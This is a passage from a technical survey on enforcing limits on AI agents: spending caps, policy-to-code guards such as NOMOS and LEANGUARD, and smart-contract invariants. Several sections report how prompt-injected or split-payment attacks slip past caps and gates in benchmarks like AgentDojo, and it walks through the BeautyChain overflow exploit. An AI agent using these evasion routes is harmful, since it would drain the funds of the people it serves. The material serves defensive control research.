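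In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a related protection for device drivers that models write. The driver plans from a snapshot of the state and receives a single-use token. A trusted component rechecks the plan under a lock before acting, so one request can't take effect twice unless the system crashes. A crash between sending a payment and recording it would still leave the same uncertainty as a lost reply. They have not built or measured this design.

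### When coordination is unavoidable

All three repairs make one payment wait for another. This is quick within one database, but slow if the firm keeps copies in several places and each accepts payments. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out when the copies can safely act without consulting each other. Let S₁ and S₂ be valid states that two copies can reach independently from the same starting point, and let S₁ ⊔ S₂ be the state after merging them. The copies can avoid coordination if and only if

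I(S₁ ⊔ S₂) holds for every such S₁ and S₂

where I is the invariant. The cap fails this test. Both copies start at 3,000 and each adds a payment of 1,800. Each now has a valid total of 4,800, but the merged total is 6,600. Better software can't solve this, because a copy that hasn't heard from the other cannot know whether the other has made a payment.

Applied to the firm, their results are:

| Condition | Action | Coordination needed? |
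|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 5,000 | Add a payment | No |
| Every recipient is on the approved list | Add a payment | No |
| Every recipient is on the approved list | Remove a supplier | Yes |
| No invoice has two payments | Add a payment | Yes |
| No supplier's total exceeds 5,000 | Add a payment | Yes |
| The account balance is not negative | Add a payment | Yes |

The balanced ledger needs no coordination as long as each copy adds only balanced entries, because the merged entries then balance too.

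Bailis and colleagues also calculated how much coordination slows payments. If every payment needs agreement between servers in Virginia and Oregon, which takes 83 milliseconds, the system can process about 12 conflicting payments a second. With eight locations around the world, it can process about two. The limit applies only to payments that count toward the same total, so a firm with 40 suppliers would hardly notice it, but a company with thousands of agents under one overall cap might.

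The firm can reduce coordination by dividing the allowance in advance. With 2,000 left for supplier 17, each of two copies could approve up to 1,000 on its own, and the total could never pass 5,000. But neither copy could approve the payment of 1,800 without getting some of the other's share.

### The largest loss a cap allows

A fraudulent payment below the cap passes like any other. What a cap provides is an upper bound on the money that can leave, whatever the agent does and whatever its reasons. For the firm, the bound for one day is the smallest of three numbers:

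largest loss = min(40 × 5,000, 120,000, total cap)

The supplier caps together allow payments of 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 a day. The account holds only 120,000 and can't go negative, so the bound is 120,000 if no money comes in. The supplier caps don't lower this worst case, because an agent that pays all 40 suppliers can still empty the account. They help when only one supplier is dishonest, since that supplier can take at most 5,000 a day. To lower the worst case, the firm needs a cap on total payments. If that cap is 20,000, including fees, the bound is 20,000.

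The bound also grows with the time it takes to notice a problem. If nobody looks for three days, a daily cap of 20,000 allows a loss of 60,000. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an attacker who spread a theft over three budget periods still moved 72% of the money, because the budget reset each time. A single budget for the whole period either stopped ordinary work or had no effect, depending on its size.

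A low total cap can also block genuine payments. If the firm normally pays 15,000 a day and an agent wastes 10,000 in the morning, a cap of 20,000 will block a third of the day's genuine payments. Separate sub-budgets limit this damage. When one group of agents in the simulation spent too much, giving it its own smaller budget raised the share of work that a group that had not overspent could complete from 48% to 89%.

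### Split payments and several accounts

The *key* of a cap determines which payments it adds together. A limit on single payments adds nothing together, so an agent can split 12,000 into three payments of 4,000. A cap on each bank account fails when one supplier has several accounts. A supplier with three approved accounts could receive 15,000 a day. The firm's payment table has this weakness because it identifies recipients by account number. The cap should instead identify the account's owner, for example by company registration number, and companies with the same owner should share a total.

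Capping each agent separately can also fail to limit the total loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of 50,000 dollars per order and a cap on how often it could order. The company's limit for unrecoverable losses was 250,000 dollars a day. When a price alert led many agents to buy at once, every order passed its own checks, but the total loss averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the loss within the limit in all 300 runs. A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit, let the loss reach 1.03 times the limit when it received loss data instantly and 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 time steps late.

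In another test, an attacker split a transfer of 1.5 million dollars into small payments. The separate limits let all of it through. The shared budget of 250,000 dollars let through 459,000 dollars, because it counts only 52% of each payment, the estimated share that the company couldn't recover.

On a mix of refundable and final payments, a cap that counted only part of each payment allowed 1.8 times as much value as one that counted the full amounts. But the estimate of how much to count can be wrong. When attackers passed off final transfers as refundable, about $1 million went through and the loss exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. When the event that triggered the purchases also made the money harder to recover, the loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. For a firm with simple supplier payments, counting the full amount is probably better.

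The budget also admitted only 14% of the purchases in the burst, although each agent had a sensible reason to buy. These results come from simulations with parameters chosen by the researchers, so the exact multiples are a poor guide to what would happen in a real company. The assumption that agents go wrong together has better evidence. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action, so a firm should not count on its other agents behaving well when one fails.

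### Limits fixed before a run

Some limits let the firm calculate the worst case before an agent starts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study runs made of several steps, in which the agent may retry each step until an independent check passes. If a later step fails, the run can go back and repeat an earlier one, which they call a repair. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the permitted attempts at each step, and R the permitted number of repairs. They prove that

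total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

If the three steps allow 10, 5 and 5 attempts and the run allows two repairs, the run makes at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. The proof requires a single repair limit for the whole run. A repair restores the attempts of the steps it repeats, so if each step had its own repair limit, two steps could send work back to each other forever.

The formula doesn't cap payments, so the firm still needs its caps at the gate. If each of the 60 attempts made one payment of 5,000, the agent would spend 300,000, and the formula doesn't limit an attempt to one payment.

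Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that their own software did not enforce its time limit. A task limited to 120 seconds ran for more than 300 because the software checked the time only between attempts. A spending cap would fail the same way if the gate checked it only at the start of each task. Once they enforced the time limit, they found that most of the declared values were unrealistic. Of 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while a single attempt by a real agent typically took 48 seconds. They suggest asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it.

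More capable agents may not be much better at keeping to a budget on their own. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict how much of a budget they would still need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general capability and its awareness of the budget was only about 0.35.

### Caps on payment cards for agents

Stripe, a payments company, lets a business give each agent its own virtual card with a limit per purchase and per month, or a card that works only once (*Issuing for agents*). When the agent tries to buy something, Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the purchase is within the card's limits (*Issuing authorizations*). These checks run on Stripe's servers, so the agent can't skip them.

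Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* specifies most of what counts toward a limit. Daily and longer periods start at midnight UTC, and Stripe converts other currencies into the card's own. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards, and a limit on a replacement card also covers the cards it replaced. New cards have a default limit of 500 dollars a day. Businesses can restrict cards to certain countries and types of merchant, but controls for individual merchants are still in private preview.

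The caps are not exact. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so two purchases of 1,800 within that time might both pass when only 2,000 remains. Purchases can also cost more than the approved amount, because a merchant may add a tip or fee later. In one of Stripe's examples, a business approves 75 dollars and the merchant charges 92.

A business can add its own check on each purchase before Stripe approves it. The firm could use this to compare the merchant with its list of 40 suppliers and to keep an exact spending total using reservations. But if the firm's server doesn't answer within two seconds, the default timeout, Stripe falls back on the card's own rules. A payment to an unlisted merchant could then go through if the card allows that type of merchant.

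Stripe also offers tools that let an agent create cardholders and cards. The firm should not give these tools to an agent that makes payments, because each new cardholder's spending total would start at zero. It should also set the card's limit somewhat below the loss it can accept, to leave room for late charges and purchases that Stripe hasn't counted yet.

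## How much of a written policy can become checks

The firm's four conditions were easy to turn into checks because they concern amounts, recipients and records. Company policies also contain rules such as "confirm the details with the customer first" or "do not offer compensation unless the customer asks". To enforce such a policy on an agent, somebody has to work out which of its sentences can be tested in code.

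### Benchmarks that state no rule

Hong and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University, began with the benchmarks that researchers use to measure the safety and security of agents with tools. They found 80 and sorted them by the safety instructions that the agent receives:

| Safety instructions to the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Only a general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 |
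| Checkable rules that apply to every task | 5 |
| Checkable rules for individual tasks | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

So 68 of the 80, or 85%, contain no verifiable requirement. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent fails if it helps a user forge a passport, but its instructions don't tell it to refuse. CRMArenaPro, which tests agents on customer records, includes two tasks with almost the same question about whether a sales lead is qualified. To pass, the agent must answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds, so no consistent rule fits both.

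All five benchmarks with general rules test agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings. The rules for such an agent are easier to list because it has few tools. The review covers only research benchmarks, and companies' own policies may well be more specific.

### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies rule by rule. The first is the airline policy from τ²-bench, and the second is for a voice assistant in a car, from a benchmark called CAR-bench. The third is for a medical agent. The benchmark they chose for it, MedAgentBench, has no safety policy, so they had language models generate one, with no medical expert involved. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the agent's job and tools, and another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis.

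For each rule, they asked whether any of six kinds of check could enforce it:

| Check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | The agent can cancel a flight only if no part of it has been flown |
| Schema constraint | The model's output must be a valid tool call or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | No other tool runs until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Data about other passengers never reaches the agent |
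| User confirmation | The software itself asks the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, the customer sees a fixed summary |

They left out sentences that place no requirement on the agent, such as "User's profile contains their email". These are the results for the remaining rules:

| Policy | Rules | Enforceable by any check | Enforceable by API validation |
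|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 (67%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 (61%) |
| Medical records (generated) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 (28%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 (48%) |

API validation is a precondition like those on the firm's payment tool. In the study, it covers 81%, 65% and 47% of the enforceable rules, and the last column gives these shares as numbers of rules. Such preconditions therefore cover about half of all the rules, enforceable or not.

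Preconditions can also cover some of the other checks. If the software asks the customer for confirmation and stores the answer, the answer becomes part of the state, and a precondition can require it. Preconditions can also enforce rules about the order of calls once the software keeps a log. A response template, however, only fixes what the customer reads and doesn't prevent any action.

Most of these checks are easy to write. Only five of the 93 enforceable rules needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, and all five were medical.

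The overall figure of 74% depends heavily on the generated policy. Without it, code could enforce 59 of 69 rules, or 86%. But researchers wrote those rules for benchmarks, probably with testing in mind, so a real company's policy might be harder to enforce.

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code could not enforce:

- rules about tone, such as staying neutral;
- rules against making things up;
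- rules about the course of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details;
- rules that need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

A designer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can test this easily, but it would wrongly block a customer who writes "I want my money back".

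### Violations and task success with the checks

In a third study, Hong and colleagues built the checks and measured their effect. The airline results, given earlier, showed no significant change in task success. GPT-5 also ran the other two sets of tasks:

| Tasks and tools | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| In-car assistant, without checks | 21% | 59% |
| In-car assistant, with checks | 0% | 72% |
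| Medical records, general web requests | 39% | 64% |
| Medical records, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% |
| Medical records, eight specific tools with checks | 0% | 67% |

The violation counts are zero by design, because the same checks define a violation and block it. CAR-bench's own compliance measure is more informative, because it covers the policy as a whole and relies partly on a language model's judgement. It rose from 83% to 97%.

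The gain in completed tasks was statistically significant for the in-car assistant. It was also significant for medical records when both agents had the eight specific tools, but the gain from 64% to 67% over the agent with general web requests could be due to chance. Replacing general web requests with specific tools also reduced violations from 39% to 23% before the researchers added any checks.

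### Rules about what the customer said

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It estimates that about two thirds of the requirements on the τ²-bench airline agent are procedural, so a guard that sees only a call's arguments can't check them. Such a guard can't tell whether the customer confirmed the booking, whether the agent offered insurance and got an answer, or whether the agent looked up the reservation first.

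The two findings are compatible because they assume guards with access to different records. Consider an agent that proposes to cancel a reservation and compensate the customer:

| Rule | What the check has to read |
|---|---|
| The compensation is at most 200 | The call's arguments |
| No part of the flight has been flown | The flight database |
| The agent looked up the reservation first | A log of the agent's earlier calls |
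| The customer agreed to this cancellation | A stored confirmation |
| The customer asked for compensation unprompted | The conversation itself |

A guard that reads only the arguments can enforce the first rule. Hong and colleagues let their checks read the database and the log and prompt the customer directly, so these checks can also enforce the next three. Only the last rule needs a person or another model to interpret the conversation.

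The two groups probably also count differently. Kang and colleagues had a model write a separate checklist for each of the six tools that change data, so a single policy rule about confirmation can appear in several lists.

Kang and colleagues show that a guard needs to see the conversation before a call, because two identical calls can require different decisions if they follow different conversations. Their guard is a second language model that reads the policy and the conversation. When they removed the conversation, the guard blocked every change the agent proposed in 104 runs of tasks that required a change. When they restored it, 26% of those runs succeeded.

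They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python code and cannot see the conversation. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard helped one agent but harmed the other two, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. PolicyGuard helped all three, although the gain is statistically clear only in the pooled results. But PolicyGuard relies on a model's judgement, so it can't rule out an action the way a precondition can.

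### One airline policy, translated three times

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand. A company with long policies that change often would rather have a model write the first draft. Researchers have built three systems that do this and applied each to the airline policy in τ²-bench. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy into rules for a gate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules written in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which combines code with questions for a small language model.

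| System | First draft | Review | Checks for the airline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | An open 26-billion-parameter model | Automatic tests | 10 rules |
| LEANGUARD | An AI authoring aid | People correct the rules by hand | 14 rules |
| JevAct | Claude Opus 4.6 | One automatic repair and a filter | 69 yes/no questions, plus code for six tools |

In NOMOS, people first write a fixed vocabulary of conditions, each with code that tests it. The model can only choose a condition from this vocabulary and attach it to tools. For the policy sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it chose the condition that the cabin is basic economy and attached it to the tool that changes flights. NOMOS keeps the sentence with the rule so that an auditor can compare them.

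The model drafts the rules five times, and the software keeps those that appear in most of the drafts. Of 79 airline drafts, it merged 42 duplicates, rejected 27 and kept 10. For a retail policy, it merged 45 of 53, rejected 3 and kept 5. The drop from 79 to 10 is therefore mostly due to repetition. Defects are a better measure of how well the model translated the policy, and Yu and colleagues found them in 29 airline drafts (37%) and 7 retail drafts (13%):

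| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation even for looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule applies to every tool instead of specific ones | 11 | 2 |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. No conversation could have got past authentication. NOMOS detected the conflict by comparing lists of tool names and exempted those two tools.

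To see how much the tests mattered, Yu and colleagues produced another set of drafts with all the tests turned off. In that set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. One of its 15 airline rules required authentication, which no airline tool performs, so it would have blocked every call.

A missing rule is harder to notice than a rule that blocks everything, because it produces no error. The model drafted rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate in tests, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules, one of which limits which card or account can receive a refund.

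A rule can also exist but never take effect. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one prohibition depended on an argument called "recipient", but the tool it was meant to restrict had no such argument, so the prohibition never applied. Attacks got through in 15 of 105 runs. After NOMOS replaced the condition with a broader one, no attacks got through, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 14%. The broader rule refused any target that the user had not named, and much of the legitimate work involved targets that the agent found by reading messages.

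### Working rules that refuse the wrong calls

A rule can pass every structural test and still be wrong. A telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests when the bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send one.

NOMOS catches such errors by replaying runs recorded from an agent that had no gate. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. It flagged the telecom rule, which would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

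No airline rule reached 90%. The closest was the rule that customers must confirm each change, which would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings and 31 of the 43 flight changes in successful runs. Most of these refusals occurred because NOMOS accepts each confirmation only once, so if an agent makes two changes after one "yes", the gate refuses the second. In a live run, the agent could ask again, so these figures overstate how much work the rule would prevent.

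Whether such refusals are false blocks depends on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues require a new confirmation for each change, but a model that reviewed some of the same calls accepted one "yes" for several changes the agent had announced together. Someone at the airline would have to decide which reading is right, because the compiler can't resolve an ambiguity in the text.

The basic-economy rule contains a clear mistake. The policy allows these customers to upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocks every use of the tool that changes flights. In a sample of 15 refusals, all were for cabin upgrades, and at least four of those upgrades should have gone through. (The model that reviewed the other 11 found different grounds for refusing them.)

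The researchers' handwritten rules contained the same mistake. When the two sets were compared, the handwritten rules also refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules had refused. The researchers found the error only when they checked individual calls against the policy itself. A company that tests its compiled rules against another translation of the same policy could miss errors in the same way.

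### What a proof covers

LEANGUARD admits a call under this condition:

allow the call if and only if (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error)

The last part means that missing data leads to a refusal. Sankar and colleagues prove that the code follows this definition for every possible history of calls, including for rules about earlier events. The proof excludes bugs in the program that evaluates the rules but not errors in the rules themselves, so it would still succeed if the basic-economy rule were written in Lean.

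The 45 rules for three τ²-bench policies take up 583 lines and include only requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two of the rules are stricter than the original policies. In tests, 164 blocked calls broke no rules except these two.

LEANGUARD accepts each confirmation only once, and only for the exact action and details the customer saw. This turns a rule about the conversation into a precondition on stored data, but the proof doesn't cover how the software creates that data. In the experiments, a language model replaced the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded the wrong thing, such as an approval that omitted the limit the customer had placed on a payment.

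### Questions for a small model

JevAct uses code to check facts in the database and a small model to answer questions about the conversation, such as "did the customer actually ask for this cancellation?" Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 86 questions for the airline's tools, and a filter removed the 17 that signaled a violation in more than 10% of a tool's recorded calls. This removes questions that the small model can't answer reliably, but it could also remove a good question about a rule that agents often break.

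After JevAct has sent a proposal back twice, the next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct is not a constraint in the sense used here.

*Think Before You Act* also reports how much each part contributed when GPT-4.1 attempted 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No checks | 50% |
| Questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and questions | 72% |
| An objection to every change, whether right or wrong | 50% |

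Code accounts for most of the gain, although each version ran only once and 68% and 72% differ by just two tasks. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the content of the objections, not just from a second chance. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, random objections helped as much as the real ones. Higher task success is therefore weak evidence that a set of checks is correct.

### What the rules blocked

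To avoid measuring NOMOS with its own rules, Yu and colleagues counted violations with the handwritten set. The table shows the share of the agent's changes to the database that broke a rule:

| Policy | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66%) | 3 of 116 (3%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (31%) | 40 of 582 (7%) |

The figures without the gate depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes, they fall to 37% and 14%. The handwritten set also contains the basic-economy mistake, but this accounts for only 10 of the 234 airline violations.

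With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but its success rate rose from 39% to 48%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%. Neither increase is statistically significant, though the gains measured over two, three and four attempts are. Success on the retail tasks was roughly unchanged. A guard modelled on PolicyGuard achieved about the same success on the airline tasks, but the runs took 74% longer because a model had to review each change.

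Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on 278 tasks. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none, which again follows from the gate's design. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule. Only the first drop is statistically significant. Most of the loss was on retail tasks, where one of the two overly strict rules blocked many calls.

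The researchers also ran LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This was mainly because the researchers gave the agents permission only to read data, so any task that required a change failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, success on those tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%.

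### Why a count of rules can mislead

All these shares count every rule equally, so a rule about tone counts as much as one about the dose of a drug. For the medical agent, Hong and colleagues classed 34 rules as enforceable but did not write checks for ten of them because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as which dosage units are appropriate for each medicine. A mistake in dosage units could injure a patient, so the ten missing checks may matter more than many of the rules they enforced.

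Counts of blocked calls have the same problem. LEANGUARD blocked 1,702 calls in the τ²-bench tests, but 534 of them were attempts to use tools that the agent didn't have, mostly ones on the customer's own phone. Without the gate, none of the invalid calls like these changed anything. Another 338 blocked calls were changes that the customer had not confirmed. In NOMOS, missing confirmations caused 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the retail ones. Some of those customers would have been charged for something they didn't want, while others would have agreed if asked.

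Counting the rules that become checks also doesn't measure the harms those checks miss. Yu and colleagues wrote a short policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks, which NOMOS turned into three rules. The gate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero and refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent still made a payment the attacker had asked for, to someone the user had paid before. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totaled $41,250. The rules allowed these payments because the recipients were known, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks.

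An agent's mistakes can pass the checks for the same reason even when there is no attacker. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 labelled calls that would have changed data, of which 101 were incorrect. Of those 101, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions cover the airline's policy and not what the customer wanted. Translating more of the policy would not catch an agent that books a permitted flight on the wrong day.

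Suppose code can enforce nine of the ten rules in the firm's payment policy. Coverage is 90% whether the remaining rule is "write politely to suppliers" or "make sure the goods have arrived", but only leaving the second unenforced lets the agent pay for deliveries that never came.

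## How many real thefts an invariant would have stopped

The best evidence on whether machine-checked conditions prevent theft comes from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain (a public record of transactions stored on many computers). Thieves have attacked hundreds of these programs, and researchers have since tested which conditions would have stopped the attacks. In this field, "invariant" means any condition that a contract checks, including those that would be called preconditions or postconditions on one of the firm's tools.

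### Why smart contracts are a useful test

Anyone can call a smart contract, and its code is often public, so attackers can study it for as long as they like. Real adversaries with a lot to gain therefore test the checks, whereas a benchmark includes only the attacks its designers thought of.

A failed check also has a clear effect. In Solidity, the main language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, developers write `require(condition)`. If the condition is false, the blockchain undoes everything the transaction did, including payments to other contracts. (One contract can also catch a failure in another contract that it called and carry on, in which case the blockchain undoes only the inner call.)

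Because a blockchain keeps a full history, researchers can add a condition to an old contract, rerun its past transactions and see whether the theft would have failed. They can also see which honest transactions would have failed, which is hard to measure on a benchmark because its legitimate tasks are invented.

### Twenty-eight thefts

*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) draws on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of programs that reproduce real thefts. The collection includes 359 attacks on Ethereum contracts between July 2017 and June 2026. For each theft selected for the study, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours writing an invariant that would have stopped it. They could use the contract's source code, published accounts of the theft and the program that reproduces it. This produced a set of 28 thefts, each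 with an invariant.

To test an invariant, the researchers ran each past transaction on two versions of the contract, with and without the invariant. Both runs began from the same starting state, so any difference must come from the invariant. They compared whether the transaction succeeded, which inner calls it made and what numbers it stored.

All 28 invariants blocked their theft. The researchers sorted them into eight families:

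| Family | Invariants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and exchange rates | 8 | An exchange returns at least 99.5% of the amount put in |
| Ledger and supply | 6 | The total number of tokens stays under a fixed cap |
| Access control | 4 | Callers can destroy only their own tokens |
| Interaction with other contracts | 4 | Nobody can call a function again before it has finished |
| Business rules | 2 | A user can withdraw a deposit only once |
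| Arithmetic | 2 | The total of a group payment isn't too large for the contract to store |
| Input validation | 1 | The address given for the developer is not a contract |
| Initial settings | 1 | Somebody has set the address of the trading pool |

No single kind of condition would have stopped even a third of the thefts, so a firm that relies on only one, such as spending caps, probably leaves most of its weaknesses open.

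### The BeautyChain overflow

In April 2018, an attacker created an enormous number of BeautyChain tokens. A function in the token's contract paid the same amount to several recipients. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients, checked that the sender had that many tokens, subtracted them from the sender's balance and credited each recipient.

The contract stored numbers in 256 bits, so the largest number it could hold was 2²⁵⁶ − 1. Anything larger wrapped around to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵:

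total = 2 × 2²⁵⁵ = 2²⁵⁶, which the contract stored as 0

Every sender has at least 0 tokens, so the check passed. The contract then subtracted 0 from the attacker's balance and gave each recipient 2²⁵⁵ tokens.

The invariant that blocks this is a precondition on the amount:

amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / number of recipients

With two recipients, the right side rounds down to 2²⁵⁵ − 1. The attacker's amount is larger by one, so the contract rejects the call. This precondition is the weakest that prevents the overflow, because it rejects only calls whose total doesn't fit in 256 bits. In the replay, it changed none of the contract's 43,952 earlier transactions, although one was inconclusive.

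A balanced-ledger invariant could have missed this theft. The attack raised the sum of all balances by 2²⁵⁶, and in 256-bit arithmetic adding 2²⁵⁶ is the same as adding 0. If the contract had computed the sum with the same faulty arithmetic, the invariant check would have passed.

### Why the perfect score is misleading

The researchers included a theft in their set only if they had found an invariant that stopped it. They could not write one for 25 other attacks, which they attribute to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the contracts. If those attacks count as failures, invariants stopped 28 of 53 attacks, or 53%.

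With more time, they would probably have solved some of the 25. But they also knew how each theft had worked, which the original developers did not. A careful developer might have written some of the 28 invariants anyway, such as the rule that a user can withdraw a deposit only once, but would have been much less likely to think of checking whether one particular price had moved by more than 10%.

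The 28 thefts add up to about 1.07 billion dollars, but about 97% of that came from two tokens with overflow bugs, BeautyChain and SmartMesh. The other 26 thefts took roughly 34 million dollars in total, and many took less than 100,000 dollars each. The 900 million dollars attributed to BeautyChain is a nominal value, since nobody could have sold that many tokens at the market price. Solidity has blocked overflows by default since 2020, so developers no longer need to write an invariant against them.

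### What the invariants did to honest transactions

Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 transactions from before the thefts, and 98.3% had the same result with the invariant as without it. However, about 93% of these transactions came from two contracts, BeautyChain and a token called grok, whose invariants changed almost none of the results. Without those two contracts, the share with the same result falls to 80% (6,282 of 7,838).

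Another 296 transactions were inconclusive, mostly because the replay allowed more computation than the original transaction had paid for. The remaining 1,526 had a different result because of the invariant:

| Reason for the change | Transactions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant forbade a legitimate kind of call | 870 | Yearn, QTN |
| A numerical limit was too tight | 99 | Inverse Finance, HoppyFrog, grok |
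| A user did something the designers had not intended, without malice | 467 | Nimbus, OMPx |
| The transaction was an earlier theft or a rescue | 90 | Anyswap, APEMAGA, Opyn |

The first two rows are false blocks, totaling 969 transactions, or 64% of the changes. In 45 of these, the invariant did not refuse the transaction, but the stored numbers came out different. With BeautyChain and grok again excluded, the invariants wrongly affected 12% of all replayed transactions.

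Yearn, an investment service, lost about 11 million dollars in February 2021. The attacker used a function called `earn`, which anyone could call. The researchers' invariant allowed only the service's governance account to call it. But 88 of the 93 earlier calls came from an automated program that ran on a regular schedule to manage the investments, and the invariant would have blocked all of them. An easy fix is to add the program's account to the list of permitted callers, which would still keep out the attacker.

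The error in the Inverse Finance invariant is harder to fix. Inverse Finance, a lending service, lost 1.26 million dollars in June 2022 after an attacker manipulated the price it used to value a token. The attacker funded this with a *flash loan*, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. The invariant rejected any price more than 10% away from a reference value. That stopped the attack, but it also affected 41 of 49 earlier transactions, because the price had often moved that far in ordinary trading. The researchers suggest a wider band that adjusts to how much the price normally fluctuates, though this would give an attacker more room to manipulate the price.

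The 467 unintended uses are difficult to classify. Nearly all were trades by ordinary customers of Nimbus, an exchange, that broke a rule the contract was supposed to enforce but didn't. The exchange would say that refusing these trades was correct, but the customers might call the refusals false blocks. If they count as false blocks, only 90 of the 1,526 changes are clearly correct refusals.

Even those 90 include some well-meant transactions. After the first theft from Anyswap, a friendly hacker used the same weakness to move the remaining money to safety before another thief could take it. The invariant would block the rescue as well as the theft, because the contract cannot distinguish between them. But blocking the first theft would have made the rescue unnecessary.

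The researchers found no earlier transactions to replay for six of the 28 contracts, so it is unknown how often those invariants would have blocked honest users. One of these invariants, for the lending service OnyxDAO, requires a repayment to equal exactly the amount borrowed, and nobody can tell how often honest users would have paid a different amount.

### Invariants written by software

Few organisations can spend eight hours of expert work on every function that handles money. Bobadilla and colleagues therefore tested three tools that produce invariants automatically. InvCon and its successor InvCon+ look for conditions that held throughout a contract's past transactions. FLAMES is a language model that reads the contract's source code and fills in missing checks. Unlike the models that translated the airline policy, these tools don't start from a text that states the rules.

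Together, the tools recovered 2 of the 28 invariants, and FLAMES recovered both. A tool's output had to match the handwritten invariant, so a different condition that would also have stopped the theft earned no credit.

*FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) measured directly whether the model's invariants stop attacks. On 108 vulnerable contracts, the best versions stopped 22 attacks (20%) without failing any tests of normal behaviour. The paper had already presented one of the two matches, the APEMAGA token, as a successful case study.

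FLAMES is much better at reproducing ordinary checks. When Eshghie and colleagues removed 5,000 checks that developers had written, the model restored 44.5% of them exactly or in an equivalent form. But a plausible check can leave a weakness in place. In one contract, an attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract updated the balance. FLAMES required each withdrawal to be greater than zero, which is sensible but doesn't stop the attack.

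FLAMES is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, a small model from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do.

### Limits learned from normal behaviour

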